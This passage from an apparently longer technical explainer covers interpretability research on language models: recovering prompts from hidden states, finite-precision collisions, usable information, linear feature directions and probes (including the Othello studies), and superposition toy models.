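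To test the result, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two within their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model by their count, and again none were within the threshold. The closest pairs they inspected were nearly identical pieces of code that ended with different numbers of line breaks.

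In another test, each prompt was one of 10,000 random Wikipedia passages followed by the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was "dog" every time, yet in Mistral-7B no two final vectors were closer than 3.494. The final vector therefore reflects differences between prompts that don't affect the predicted word.

The paper also describes SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its vectors. Working from left to right, it tries candidates for the next token, runs the model on each, and keeps the one whose vector matches. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds on average, compared with about 3,890 seconds when it tried candidates in random order. However, SIPIT needs the vectors at every position. The theorem shows that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but the paper leaves efficient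 recovery from that vector to future work. So the "hence invertible" in the title holds in principle for the last vector, but in practice only for the full set. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a stricter definition, calling a model invertible only if an inverse can be found in practice.

### One number for every prompt

The theorem is less surprising given that the set of prompts is finite. Even a single exact pre-activation is usually enough to tell all members of a finite set apart. If you choose w at random, two different inputs x and x′ get the same weighted sum only if w is at right angles to x − x′, which has probability zero. Since there are finitely many pairs, the probability that any two inputs share a weighted sum is also zero. The weighted sum is still constant on hyperplanes, but each hyperplane contains at most one of the inputs.

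For example, suppose a neuron with weights (1, 2, 4) and no bias reads three independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its pre-activation is a different whole number from 0 to 7 for each of the eight combinations, and ReLU passes it on unchanged. Shannon's information theory measures information by how much uncertainty it removes, and in this sense the output holds all 3 bits of the input.

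Individual features can be hard to recover from the output. As the output grows from 0 to 7, the feature with weight 2 takes the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so it can't be recovered with a single threshold. The best linear prediction from the output explains 4/21 of its variance, or about 19%, compared with 76% for the feature with weight 4 and 5% for the feature with weight 1.

### Finite precision

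The argument about random weights needs exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of bits. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a layer's width alone does not limit how many inputs it can distinguish. If each of the layer's m numbers lies between −R and R and has resolution δ, the layer can distinguish at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m inputs, and this maximum grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

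A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so a 16-bit pre-activation can hold at most 16 independent yes/no features. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so even some single-token prompts must share the same 16-bit pre-activation at any given neuron. The whole vector has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, and specifying one token takes about 17 bits. There are therefore more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, so some of these prompts must share a vector. Under the theorem, this does not happen with exact numbers. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and a random sample would be very unlikely to contain two with the same vector.

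Rounding can cause collisions even when a layer has many unused values. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proves that a set of distinct vectors stays distinct as long as every error is smaller than half the smallest distance between them. He tested Llama-3 and Qwen models on prompts cut from 100,000 texts and found no collisions in 16-bit arithmetic or after rounding the stored activations to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights rather than the activation vectors, which is a much milder test of what a vector can hold.

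von Strauss also found that vectors move apart with depth mainly because they get longer. Relative to their average length, the distances stay roughly the same, so deeper layers don't clearly make prompts easier to tell apart.

### What the next reader can use

Shi and colleagues call a feature "represented" if some decoder predicts it from the layer better than a guess that ignores the layer, and "accessible" to a stated class of decoders if one of them can predict it within a stated error. In their example, a single number equals f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Applying ReLU to this number gives f₁, and applying ReLU to its negative gives f₂, except when both features are active and cancel. At p = 0.1, this decoder explains 89% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains 50% at any p.

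Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this dependence on the reader into a measure. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader may use, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. Write H_V(Y|X) for the lowest average of −log(probability of the correct value) that any of them achieves after seeing X, and H_V(Y|∅) for the lowest average without seeing X. The usable information is the improvement:

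I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information I(X;Y) if V contains every possible predictor. If V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed size, usable information is the variance that a linear regression explains, so the 19% above is usable information divided by the feature's variance.

Shannon information obeys the data-processing inequality, I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t, so a layer can never add Shannon information about a feature to what it received. A layer can, however, increase usable information, as it does when it computes exclusive-or.

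Suppose the four pairs of 0/1 inputs are equally likely, and the reader computes one weighted sum with a bias and turns it into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). As with the least-squares fit, the best it can do is answer ½ every time, so the inputs give it no usable information about exclusive-or, even though they determine the answer. If the reader instead receives the outputs of the two ReLU neurons from the previous section, r₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and r₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), it can get as close to certainty about the correct answer as you like by using large enough weights, because r₁ − 2r₂ equals exclusive-or.

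| | Before the two neurons | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon information about the input | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Shannon information about exclusive-or | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Usable information about exclusive-or | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The neurons lose half a bit because they merge (0, 1) with (1, 0), a difference that exclusive-or doesn't depend on. Xu and colleagues give decryption as a larger example. An encrypted message and its plain text hold the same Shannon information for someone with unlimited computing power and the public key, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to learning and argue that deterministic computation can also increase how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

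Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find something about the prompt, the information is still there. With exact numbers, this is true of every property of the prompt, whether or not the model has computed it. Every layer the theorem covers therefore has the same Shannon information about the prompt, although the amount of usable information can differ between layers.

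## The case that features are stored as directions

Each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the current layer's activations, which limits the information it can use. Elhage and colleagues see this as a reason to expect networks to store features as directions. They point out that weighted sums make up the vast majority of a network's arithmetic, and they argue that simple detectors produce directions, that a later neuron can read a direction in one step, and that directions help a network generalise.

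### Three arguments from the architecture

A neuron's weights act as a template. For inputs of a given length, the weighted sum is largest when the input points in the same direction as the weights, so a neuron that detects a pattern responds more strongly the better the input matches it. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by the strength of that response. The most obvious way to detect a feature therefore produces a number times a direction. Every neuron's output has exactly this form, but the number doesn't necessarily measure one meaningful feature. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, so its output direction represents a mixture of them.

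The argument about one-step reading follows from the formula for the pre-activation. Suppose a feature with value f adds f·a to the activation vector, and everything else in the vector is r. A neuron with weights w and bias b then computes

w·(r + f·a) + b = w·r + b + f·(w·a).

The feature contributes f·(w·a), whatever r is. For example, if a = (1, 1) and w = (3, −1), then w·a = 2, so a feature of strength 2 raises the pre-activation by 4 in every context. Each neuron can respond to the feature in its own way, because each has its own value of w·a: positive to be excited by it, negative to be inhibited, zero to ignore it. (This ignores normalisation.)

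If a layer instead added f·a in some contexts and −f·a in others, the same neuron's pre-activation would rise by 4 in the former and fall by 4 in the latter. The neuron could not use the feature without also having information about the context.

Elhage and colleagues also expect directions to help networks generalise. Suppose the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ by the same amount as those for "man" and "woman". A neuron that learns to respond to the difference in the first pair will then respond correctly to the second pair without further training. The best-known evidence comes from 2013, when researchers found that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". But the pattern is less general than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and below 30%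 on a larger one.

### What one-step reading does and doesn't imply

The derivation shows that if a feature has a direction, the next layer can use it consistently. Concluding that networks must store features this way requires the converse, for which the argument is weaker. If a neuron can read a feature f in one step, then some weighted sum of the activation vector's entries gives f on the data in question. This shows that f has a readout direction, but not that f always adds the same vector to the activations.

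Suppose f and c are two independent features, each either 1 or −1, and a layer holds the vector (f, f·c). A linear readout with weights (1, 0) recovers f exactly. But when f changes from −1 to 1, the vector changes by (2, 2) if c is 1 and by (2, −2) if c is −1. These two changes are at right angles, so f has no fixed representation direction, even though it has a perfect readout direction. As with (t, t²) in the first section, counting f·c as a second feature would make the representation linear.

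Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, try to prove the stronger conclusion that any feature a transformer passes through a linear reader, such as its output layer, must lie in a subspace that stays the same in every context. However, their theorem covers only features defined as having a linear readout. Their proof relies on the fact that contexts with the same reading can differ only at right angles to the readout's weight vector. The same fact holds for (f, f·c).

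They also derive a "self-reference property", which holds that the vector for the token "France" is a multiple of the direction for the feature France. If this were literally true, the vector could contain no other information about the token. But their classifier first subtracts the average over all the country tokens to remove what those tokens have in common, so the vectors must contain more than one feature. The experiment supports the weaker claim that most attention heads give a class name such as "France" a vector more similar to the average for texts about that class than to the averages for texts about other classes. In LLaMA3-8B, this was true of between 86.0% and 97.6% of heads, depending on the dataset.

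In another experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing its usual linear output layer with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same activation vectors reached only about 20%, which is still well above the 1% or so expected from guessing. With other random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. So a model with a non-linear reader can learn a linearly readable solution, but it doesn't have to.

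In an ordinary transformer, several more layers process the middle layers' activation vectors before the model makes its prediction, and together those later layers are a non-linear reader. If only a much later layer needs a feature, the layers in between can decode it gradually, so the middle layers don't have to store it as a direction. Elhage and colleagues accept that networks could do this, but their intuition is that it would usually be inefficient.

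### Log-odds at the output layer

The last activation vector does have a linear reader. Call this vector h. The model has a fixed vector v_y for each token y in its vocabulary and gives the token the score h·v_y. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(h·v_y) / S,

where S is the sum of exp(h·v_y) over the whole vocabulary. S cancels when we compare two tokens, so

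log(P(queen) / P(king)) = h·(v_queen − v_king).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of "queen" against "king", and the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of h. If h = (2, 1), v_queen = (1, 1) and v_king = (0, 1), the log-odds are 2, which makes "queen" about 7.4 times as likely as "king".

The equation holds for any two tokens, even in a model with random weights, so it doesn't show that the model has a direction for grammatical or biological sex. The model has such a direction only if differences such as v_queen − v_king and v_woman − v_man are roughly parallel, which depends on what the model has learned.

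Park, Choe and Veitch built a theory on this equation in 2024. According to Lee and colleagues, it distinguishes three notions of linear representation for a concept that can be changed on its own, such as male to female:

- Subspace: all pairs that differ only in the concept, such as king and queen, differ along a shared direction.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept.
- Intervention: adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, changes the concept in the model's output and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

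The talk on this theory, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, explains that softmax links the three notions. If the pairs share a direction among the token vectors v_y, that direction works as a probe on h. A matching direction among the values of h works as a steering vector.

A feature's probe direction and steering vector can differ. Suppose the token vectors differ along (1, 0) for male to female and along (1, 1) for English to French. Adding (1, 0) to h raises the log-odds for both female and French by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds for female by 1 and leaves those for French unchanged. So the probe direction for sex is (1, 0), but its steering vector is (1, −1).

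Park, Choe and Veitch connect the two with what they call a causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, of which the dot product is one example, and it determines which vectors count as being at right angles. Theirs has to put concepts at right angles whenever they can vary freely of each other, as sex and language can. In the example, the rule

⟨s, t⟩ = s₁t₁ − s₁t₂ − s₂t₁ + 2s₂t₂

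does this, since it gives 0 for (1, 0) and (1, 1). It also turns probes into steering vectors: for any t, ⟨(1, 0), t⟩ = t₁ − t₂, which is the ordinary dot product of t with (1, −1). With this choice of inner product, the different notions of a linear representation coincide.

Such a rule always exists for two concepts whose directions aren't parallel. A single rule that works for many concepts would be more informative, and Lee and colleagues describe evidence of this kind from Llama 2 for sex, translation and country–capital pairs, among others. They also report the objection that even random vectors are nearly at right angles in a space with many dimensions, and that rescaling the space can put concepts nearly at right angles even when they can't vary freely. The theory also doesn't easily cover features without natural opposites, such as the mention of a particular bridge.

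This argument does not cover middle layers. The later layers turn a middle layer's activation vector x into h through some function F, so the log-odds are F(x)·(v_queen − v_king). These are linear in x only if the later layers act linearly in the relevant respect. Yet the studies in the survey usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a network. In one 28-layer model, for example, probes and steering for six properties, including refusal and truthfulness, worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this pattern as an open problem.

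### What training favours

A network could use other encodings in its middle layers, but training may favour directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified model of text in which hidden concepts determine the next token. It shows that two things together promote linear representations: the standard training objective, softmax with cross-entropy (a penalty of −log P for the correct token), and gradient descent's tendency to favour some solutions over others. This theory, like that of Park, Choe and Veitch, applies only to the last layer.

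*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, a 2026 conference paper, examines which concepts become linearly readable. It assumes a fixed set of "interactions", roughly combinations of input elements that help to predict the next token, and a layer too narrow to keep them all. It shows that training with cross-entropy then favours interactions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, where the interactions are at right angles, each interaction's priority is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is, so a rare but very useful interaction can rank as high as a common one of little use.

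In the general case, the law picks out a subspace rather than individual named features, after a rescaling that evens out how much the data vary in each direction. Any set of axes for that subspace is as good as any other, so the law gives weaker support to the view that each feature has its own direction. The paper tested its predictions on synthetic data, transformers trained for the purpose and pretrained language models. The predicted directions were the most linearly readable in all three, and in the controlled settings they were also the best for steering.

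Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, follow the process through training. Their data have two features, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They take the vector from the average circle to the average square, once for red objects and once for blue ones, and compute the cosine between the two. This alignment score, α, is 1 if changing the shape has the same effect in both colours, so it directly measures the consistency that the one-step argument relies on.

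With s and c standing for shape and colour, each 1 or −1, the average vectors have the form

constant + s·A + c·B + s·c·D.

The product s·c is the exclusive-or of the two features. Changing the shape changes the vector by 2(A + D) for one colour and by 2(A − D) for the other. If A and D are at right angles, the cosine between these changes is

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |D|²/|A|².

The direction for shape becomes less consistent as a layer stores the exclusive-or more strongly. The earlier layer that held (f, f·c) has A = (1, 0) and D = (0, 1), so ν = 1 and α = 0, but a probe can still read f perfectly. However, α matters for generalisation because a probe that learns shape only from red objects learns the direction A + D. Yang and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, such a probe makes more errors on blue objects when α is lower.

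For a linear network with one hidden layer and a squared-error objective, they solve the whole course of α exactly, assuming that the output weights are always at their best values and that the data are symmetric in the two features. Training ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x and ν_y are the values of ν for the raw inputs and for the correct answers. If the answers give shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and the alignment becomes perfect. If ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.25, α ends at about 0.33, between the inputs' score of 0 and the answers' score of 0.6. More layers bring it closer to the answers' score: by the paper's formula for deep networks, it ends at 0.48 with three hidden layers and 0.55 with nine.

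The alignment can also rise above its final value during training and then fall back. With smaller starting weights, it rises higher and stays there longer, so a network may seem to have settled on a consistent direction when more training would make that direction less consistent.

These predictions broadly held for small image-recognition networks that broke the theory's assumptions. Across 20 random starts, deeper networks ended with higher alignment, and within an eight-layer network, later layers ended with higher alignment than earlier ones. The theory does not explain why language models show the clearest linear structure in their middle layers, since it predicts that α changes steadily in one direction from the input to the last layer. Next-token prediction is also less tidy than predicting shape and colour labels, because the correct token is a random draw from many possible continuations.

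Yang and colleagues also compare pre-activations with neuron outputs. They prove that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, applying leaky ReLU (including ordinary ReLU) or the S-shaped error function never moves α further from zero. A concept with a consistent direction among the pre-activations therefore tends to have a less consistent one among the outputs.

To test this in a language model, they removed the GELU function from the feed-forward layer just before the point of measurement in Gemma 4 E2B, so its inputs passed through unchanged. They used 18 concepts, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs. Alignment improved for all 18 concepts, and probes generalised at least as well for 17. But average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, so GELU does little damage here.

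### The Othello result

The most cited evidence that networks store features as directions comes from work in 2022 and 2023 on models that predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it encloses. The models' input is a list of moves, without the board itself.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that a non-linear probe could recover the board from the model's activation vectors, while linear probes did poorly. That looked like a clear example of a non-linear representation. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes on the same eight-layer model with different labels. Instead of black, white or empty, each square was "mine", "yours" or empty, from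 the point of view of the player about to move. They measured accuracy at eight points along the residual stream, numbered 0 to 7, four of which appear here:

| Probe | Point 0 | Point 1 | Point 4 | Point 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

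The gap between the linear probes is what we would expect if a disc's colour is the exclusive-or of "mine or yours" and "whose turn". If black and "mine" are coded as 1, and white and "yours" as −1, then the disc's colour is "mine or yours" multiplied by the colour of the player to move. So even if the layer stores both factors as directions, no single weighted sum gives the disc's colour.

The 75% accuracy may reflect almost no information about colour. Averaged over a game, a little under half of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 73%. If the test included only positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would mean the same thing, and the linear probe for colour should do as well as the probe for "mine". Whether a feature is linearly readable therefore depends on the data as well as on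 the layer.

Using "mine" and "yours" also makes sense for this model because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players. A move is legal if it encloses a row of the opponent's discs. With directions for "mine" and "yours", the same neurons can detect such a row whoever is to move, whereas with directions for black and white they would also have to take the turn into account.

Nanda and colleagues could also use the directions to edit the model's representation of the board. When they added the directions to the stream to flip a disc, the model's predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, measured against the legal moves on the altered board. The average was 2.72 with no edit and 0.12 with the more complicated non-linear method from 2022.

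The 99% figure includes squares that are easy to work out from the moves. A disc that no one has turned over belongs to whoever played it, so a probe can get many squares right even if the model hasn't worked out any captures. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the result, with accuracies from 90.8% to 99.5% depending on the layer, and found that the probe succeeded even on a model with a single layer.

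*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), which is unrelated to the paper by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, proposes a remedy for this general problem. It compares each probe score with a floor, the score achievable from simple inputs alone, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. In one experiment with a small transformer, a change in the data lowered the probe score from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The score fell because the new data contained less information about the answer, not because the representation had become worse.

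The Othello model's picture of the board may also be incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the model often identified the legal moves before the layer where the whole board could first be read, so it may have shortcuts that don't need the board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) discusses newer findings that the picture is fragile, especially for different boards with the same legal moves. It attributes this to the part of the training signal that comes directly from the next move, which rewards only features that help predict that move, and telling these boards apart doesn't help with that.

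For the view that features are directions, the Othello result is both encouraging and awkward. An apparent counterexample became strong support once researchers found the right features. But if a failed linear probe can always mean that they tested the wrong feature, it is hard to say what would count against the view. Nanda and colleagues raise the problem themselves. Suppose a physics model had a neuron whose value was the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity that Newton's law of gravity uses. (Lee and colleagues separate a strong form of the hypothesis, about all features, from a weak one, about some, and only the strong form is easy to refute.)

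### Frequency in the training data

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, chose the features in advance and asked when a linear description works. They studied about two dozen factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a single linear map, W·s + b, from the middle-layer vector s of the subject (France) to the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the object (Paris). They then used the map to edit the subject's vector to make the model give a different answer, and measured how often this worked, a success rate they call causality.

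The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and object appeared together in the training data, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. On average, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, the researchers could count appearances up to each stage of training. The threshold was much the same early and late, so success depended on how often the model had seen the pairs rather than how long it had trained.

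This fits the 2026 result that cross-entropy favours common and useful interactions, although Merullo and colleagues did not measure usefulness, and a correlation doesn't show that frequency causes linearity. Models also recall frequent facts best, but they found that causality in OLMo-7B correlated more strongly with frequency (0.82) than with accuracy (0.74). In some cases the linear map formed before the model could recall the facts reliably. At one stage of training, the relation between foods and their countries had a causality of 65%, while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly.

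The relation between stars and their constellations is the clearest exception. Its pairs appeared together only about 21 times on average. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B still gave the right constellation 84% of the time, but edits with the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. The model can evidently use these facts without one linear map that covers them all. Individual stars or constellations could still have directions, because a single map from all subjects to all objects is a stronger requirement than a direction for each feature. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts.

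## How more features than neurons can share one layer

A layer with 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,000 features if their directions are all at right angles to each other. In superposition, a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions overlap. This overlap affects the pre-activation of any neuron that reads one of the features.

Let the features have values f₁, …, f_d and representation directions a₁, …, a_d. If a later neuron with weights w and bias b reads feature i, its pre-activation is

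z = (w·aᵢ)fᵢ + (sum over j ≠ i of (w·aⱼ)fⱼ) + b.

The first term is the reading we want. The sum is interference, the amount that other active features add to or subtract from that reading. When features outnumber dimensions, no set of readout directions removes interference for every feature. But a feature interferes only while it is active, and a ReLU neuron outputs zero if interference makes its pre-activation negative.

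The overlap between any two feature directions can be small when there are many dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03 or −0.03. If 100 other features with random directions are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3 or −0.3, compared with 1 for the feature the neuron is reading.

### The toy model

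Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces superposition, using a small model whose features they chose themselves. Each input is a list f of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

x = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

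(The paper uses x for the feature values, so its formula is x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).) The columns of W are the representation directions. Because the second step uses the same matrix, turned on its side, each feature's readout direction equals its representation direction. Training minimises the loss

L = sum over inputs and features of Iᵢ(fᵢ − fᵢ′)²,

where Iᵢ is a number that says how important feature i is. With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the result depends on how often the features are zero:

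| Sparsity | Directions after training | Features stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Two at right angles | 2 |
| 80% | Two pairs, each pointing in opposite directions | 4 |
| 90% | Five, arranged as a pentagon | 5 |

Without the ReLU, the model stores only the m most important features, whatever the sparsity. Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the loss into two parts. For the linear model, it behaves like

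(sum over i of Iᵢ(1 − |aᵢ|²)²) + (sum over i ≠ j of Iⱼ(aⱼ·aᵢ)²).

The first part of the loss falls when the model stores another feature. Without the ReLU, the second part rises with any overlap, positive or negative, so storing more than m features is never worthwhile. With the ReLU, if only feature i is active, with strength 1, the second part becomes the sum of Iⱼ·ReLU(aⱼ·aᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps then add nothing to the loss, and a negative bias can stop small positive overlaps from adding to it as well.

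Among inputs with any active feature, greater sparsity makes it more common for only one to be active. With five features, 39% of these inputs have at least two active features at 80% sparsity, compared with 20% at 90% sparsity.

### Two features in one dimension

In the simplest case, from Shi and colleagues, the single number h = f₁ − f₂ holds two features, which two ReLU neurons read with weights 1 and −1. When only one feature is active, the other feature's neuron has a pre-activation of −1, which the ReLU sets to zero.

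Both neurons fail when both features are active, because h is then zero. If each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, this happens with probability p². Each feature has a variance of p(1 − p), so the share of it that a neuron explains is

1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This share rises from 89% at p = 0.1 to 99% at p = 0.01 and approaches 100% as the features become rarer. The best linear reader stays at 50% because each feature contributes half of the variance of h.

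Shi and colleagues compare the pair of ReLU neurons with a layer that stores f₁ perfectly and always gives zero for f₂. That layer has an average squared error of p, against 2p² for the pair, so the pair is better when p is below ½. If the layer gives the average of f₂ instead of zero, its error falls to p(1 − p), and the pair is better only when p is below ⅓.

The pair has no advantage for linear readers, which leave half of each feature's variance unexplained. The total error is the same as if one feature were dropped. Shi and colleagues show more generally that, with d uncorrelated features of equal variance in m dimensions, the total error of linear readers is at least d − m times the variance of one feature. A layer that stores m features at right angles and drops the rest already achieves this minimum.

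Elhage and colleagues also trained models with two features and one dimension. They varied the sparsity and made the second feature between 0.1 and 10 times as important as the first. The trained models either dropped one feature or stored the two in opposite directions, and the switches between these solutions were sharp. Calculating the loss for each solution gave the same pattern, with a switch wherever a different solution became the best. Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath later calculated a further solution for a version without a bias. When both features are important and often active, the model may give them the same direction, which stores roughly their sum.

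### Working through the pentagon

The five features, labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, each have a direction of length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart (cosine about 0.31), and all other pairs are 144° apart (cosine about −0.81). If only A is active, at strength 1, and there is no bias, the pre-activations for A to E are about 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero but leaves false readings of 0.31 for B and E.

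A bias of −0.31 removes these false readings too, but it lowers the reading of A from 1 to 0.69. It also hides A completely if its strength is below 0.31. With this bias, the outputs for three different inputs are:

| Active at strength 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and E | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When B and E are both active, each adds 0.31 to the pre-activation for A. The bias removes only one of these contributions, so A gets a false reading of 0.31. The readings for B and E fall to zero, because each feature subtracts 0.81 from the other's pre-activation. The directions of B and E add up to 0.62 times the direction of A, so the layer holds the same vector for "B and E at strength 1" as for "A at strength 0.62", and no other reader could correct the error.

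At 90% sparsity, only about 3.6% of inputs consist of two features that aren't neighbours, so these errors do little harm overall. For two neighbours, such as A and B, interference helps because each adds 0.31 to the other's reading, which exactly cancels the bias.

The model can also compensate for the bias with longer directions, as Elhage and colleagues found in trained pentagons. If each direction is about 1.2 times as long and the bias is −0.45, a lone feature at strength 1 gives a reading of 1. But one at strength 0.5 gives only 0.28, and B and E together now produce a false reading of 0.45 for A.

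Shi and colleagues show why rearranging the directions would not remove the interference. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair in both orders. For five directions in a plane, this minimum is 7.5, and the pentagon reaches it. However, only 0.95 of the 7.5 comes from positive overlaps, so when a single feature is active, the ReLU removes most of the interference that a linear readout would keep.

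It is unclear how far these shapes carry over to real networks. Larger toy models also produced triangles and tetrahedra, but Elhage and colleagues suspect the neat geometry comes partly from their setup. Shi and colleagues note that a toy model with a different loss tends to form one large overlapping group instead of several small shapes.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists usually call this behaviour mixed selectivity.

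A layer can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each has its own neuron. Rotating both by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons then respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so a linear reader that uses them recovers both values exactly. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out, neurons can be polysemantic even when there are as many neurons as features.

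Training can also produce polysemantic neurons by accident. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a proof that random starting weights assign some features to the same neuron even when there are more neurons than features. Random noise during training can have a similar effect, because spreading a feature over several neurons protects it when one of them fails. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

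Establishing what a neuron responds to is also hard. Researchers often look at the inputs that activate it most strongly, but Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its effect on the network's output. Inputs that activate it less strongly are often very different. Shi and colleagues cite another study in which the inputs that most strongly activated random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for real neurons. A neuron that seems to have one meaning may therefore have several, and a coherent set of examples is weak evidence that the network uses a direction as a unit.

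### Why activation functions favour alignment with neurons

In the toy model, rotating all the representation directions together does not change the output, because the output depends on those directions only through their dot products. A transformer's residual stream can also be rotated without changing the output, if we ignore normalisation and rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match. No direction in either space is special, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with individual entries of the vector.

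An activation function that acts on each entry separately does make those entries special. Suppose two features are never negative and their values are the pre-activations of two ReLU neurons. ReLU then leaves both values unchanged. If we rotate the features by −45° instead, the pre-activations are

((f₁ + f₂)/√2, (f₂ − f₁)/√2).

Suppose two features with values f₁ and f₂ share two neurons whose pre-activations are (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₂ − f₁)/√2. When f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0, the pre-activations are 0.71 and −0.71, which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). When f₁ = f₂ = ½, they are 0.71 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the next layer can't tell the two inputs apart. Aligning each feature with its own neuron avoids this loss and lets each neuron's bias set a threshold for a single feature. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis.

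They added a ReLU to the compressed layer of the toy model to test how strong this incentive is, and trained it with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active between about 20% and 50% of the time, three features had their own neurons and three more shared the remaining two. When they were active 4% of the time or less, each of the ten features used a different pair of neurons.

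Even with a privileged basis, rarer features led to more sharing. Features' alignment with neurons also depends on the neurons being off for some inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that if the compressed layer has biases of its own, the model learns positive biases that keep the neurons on. The ReLU then has no effect, which removes most of the reason for alignment.

### When interference helps

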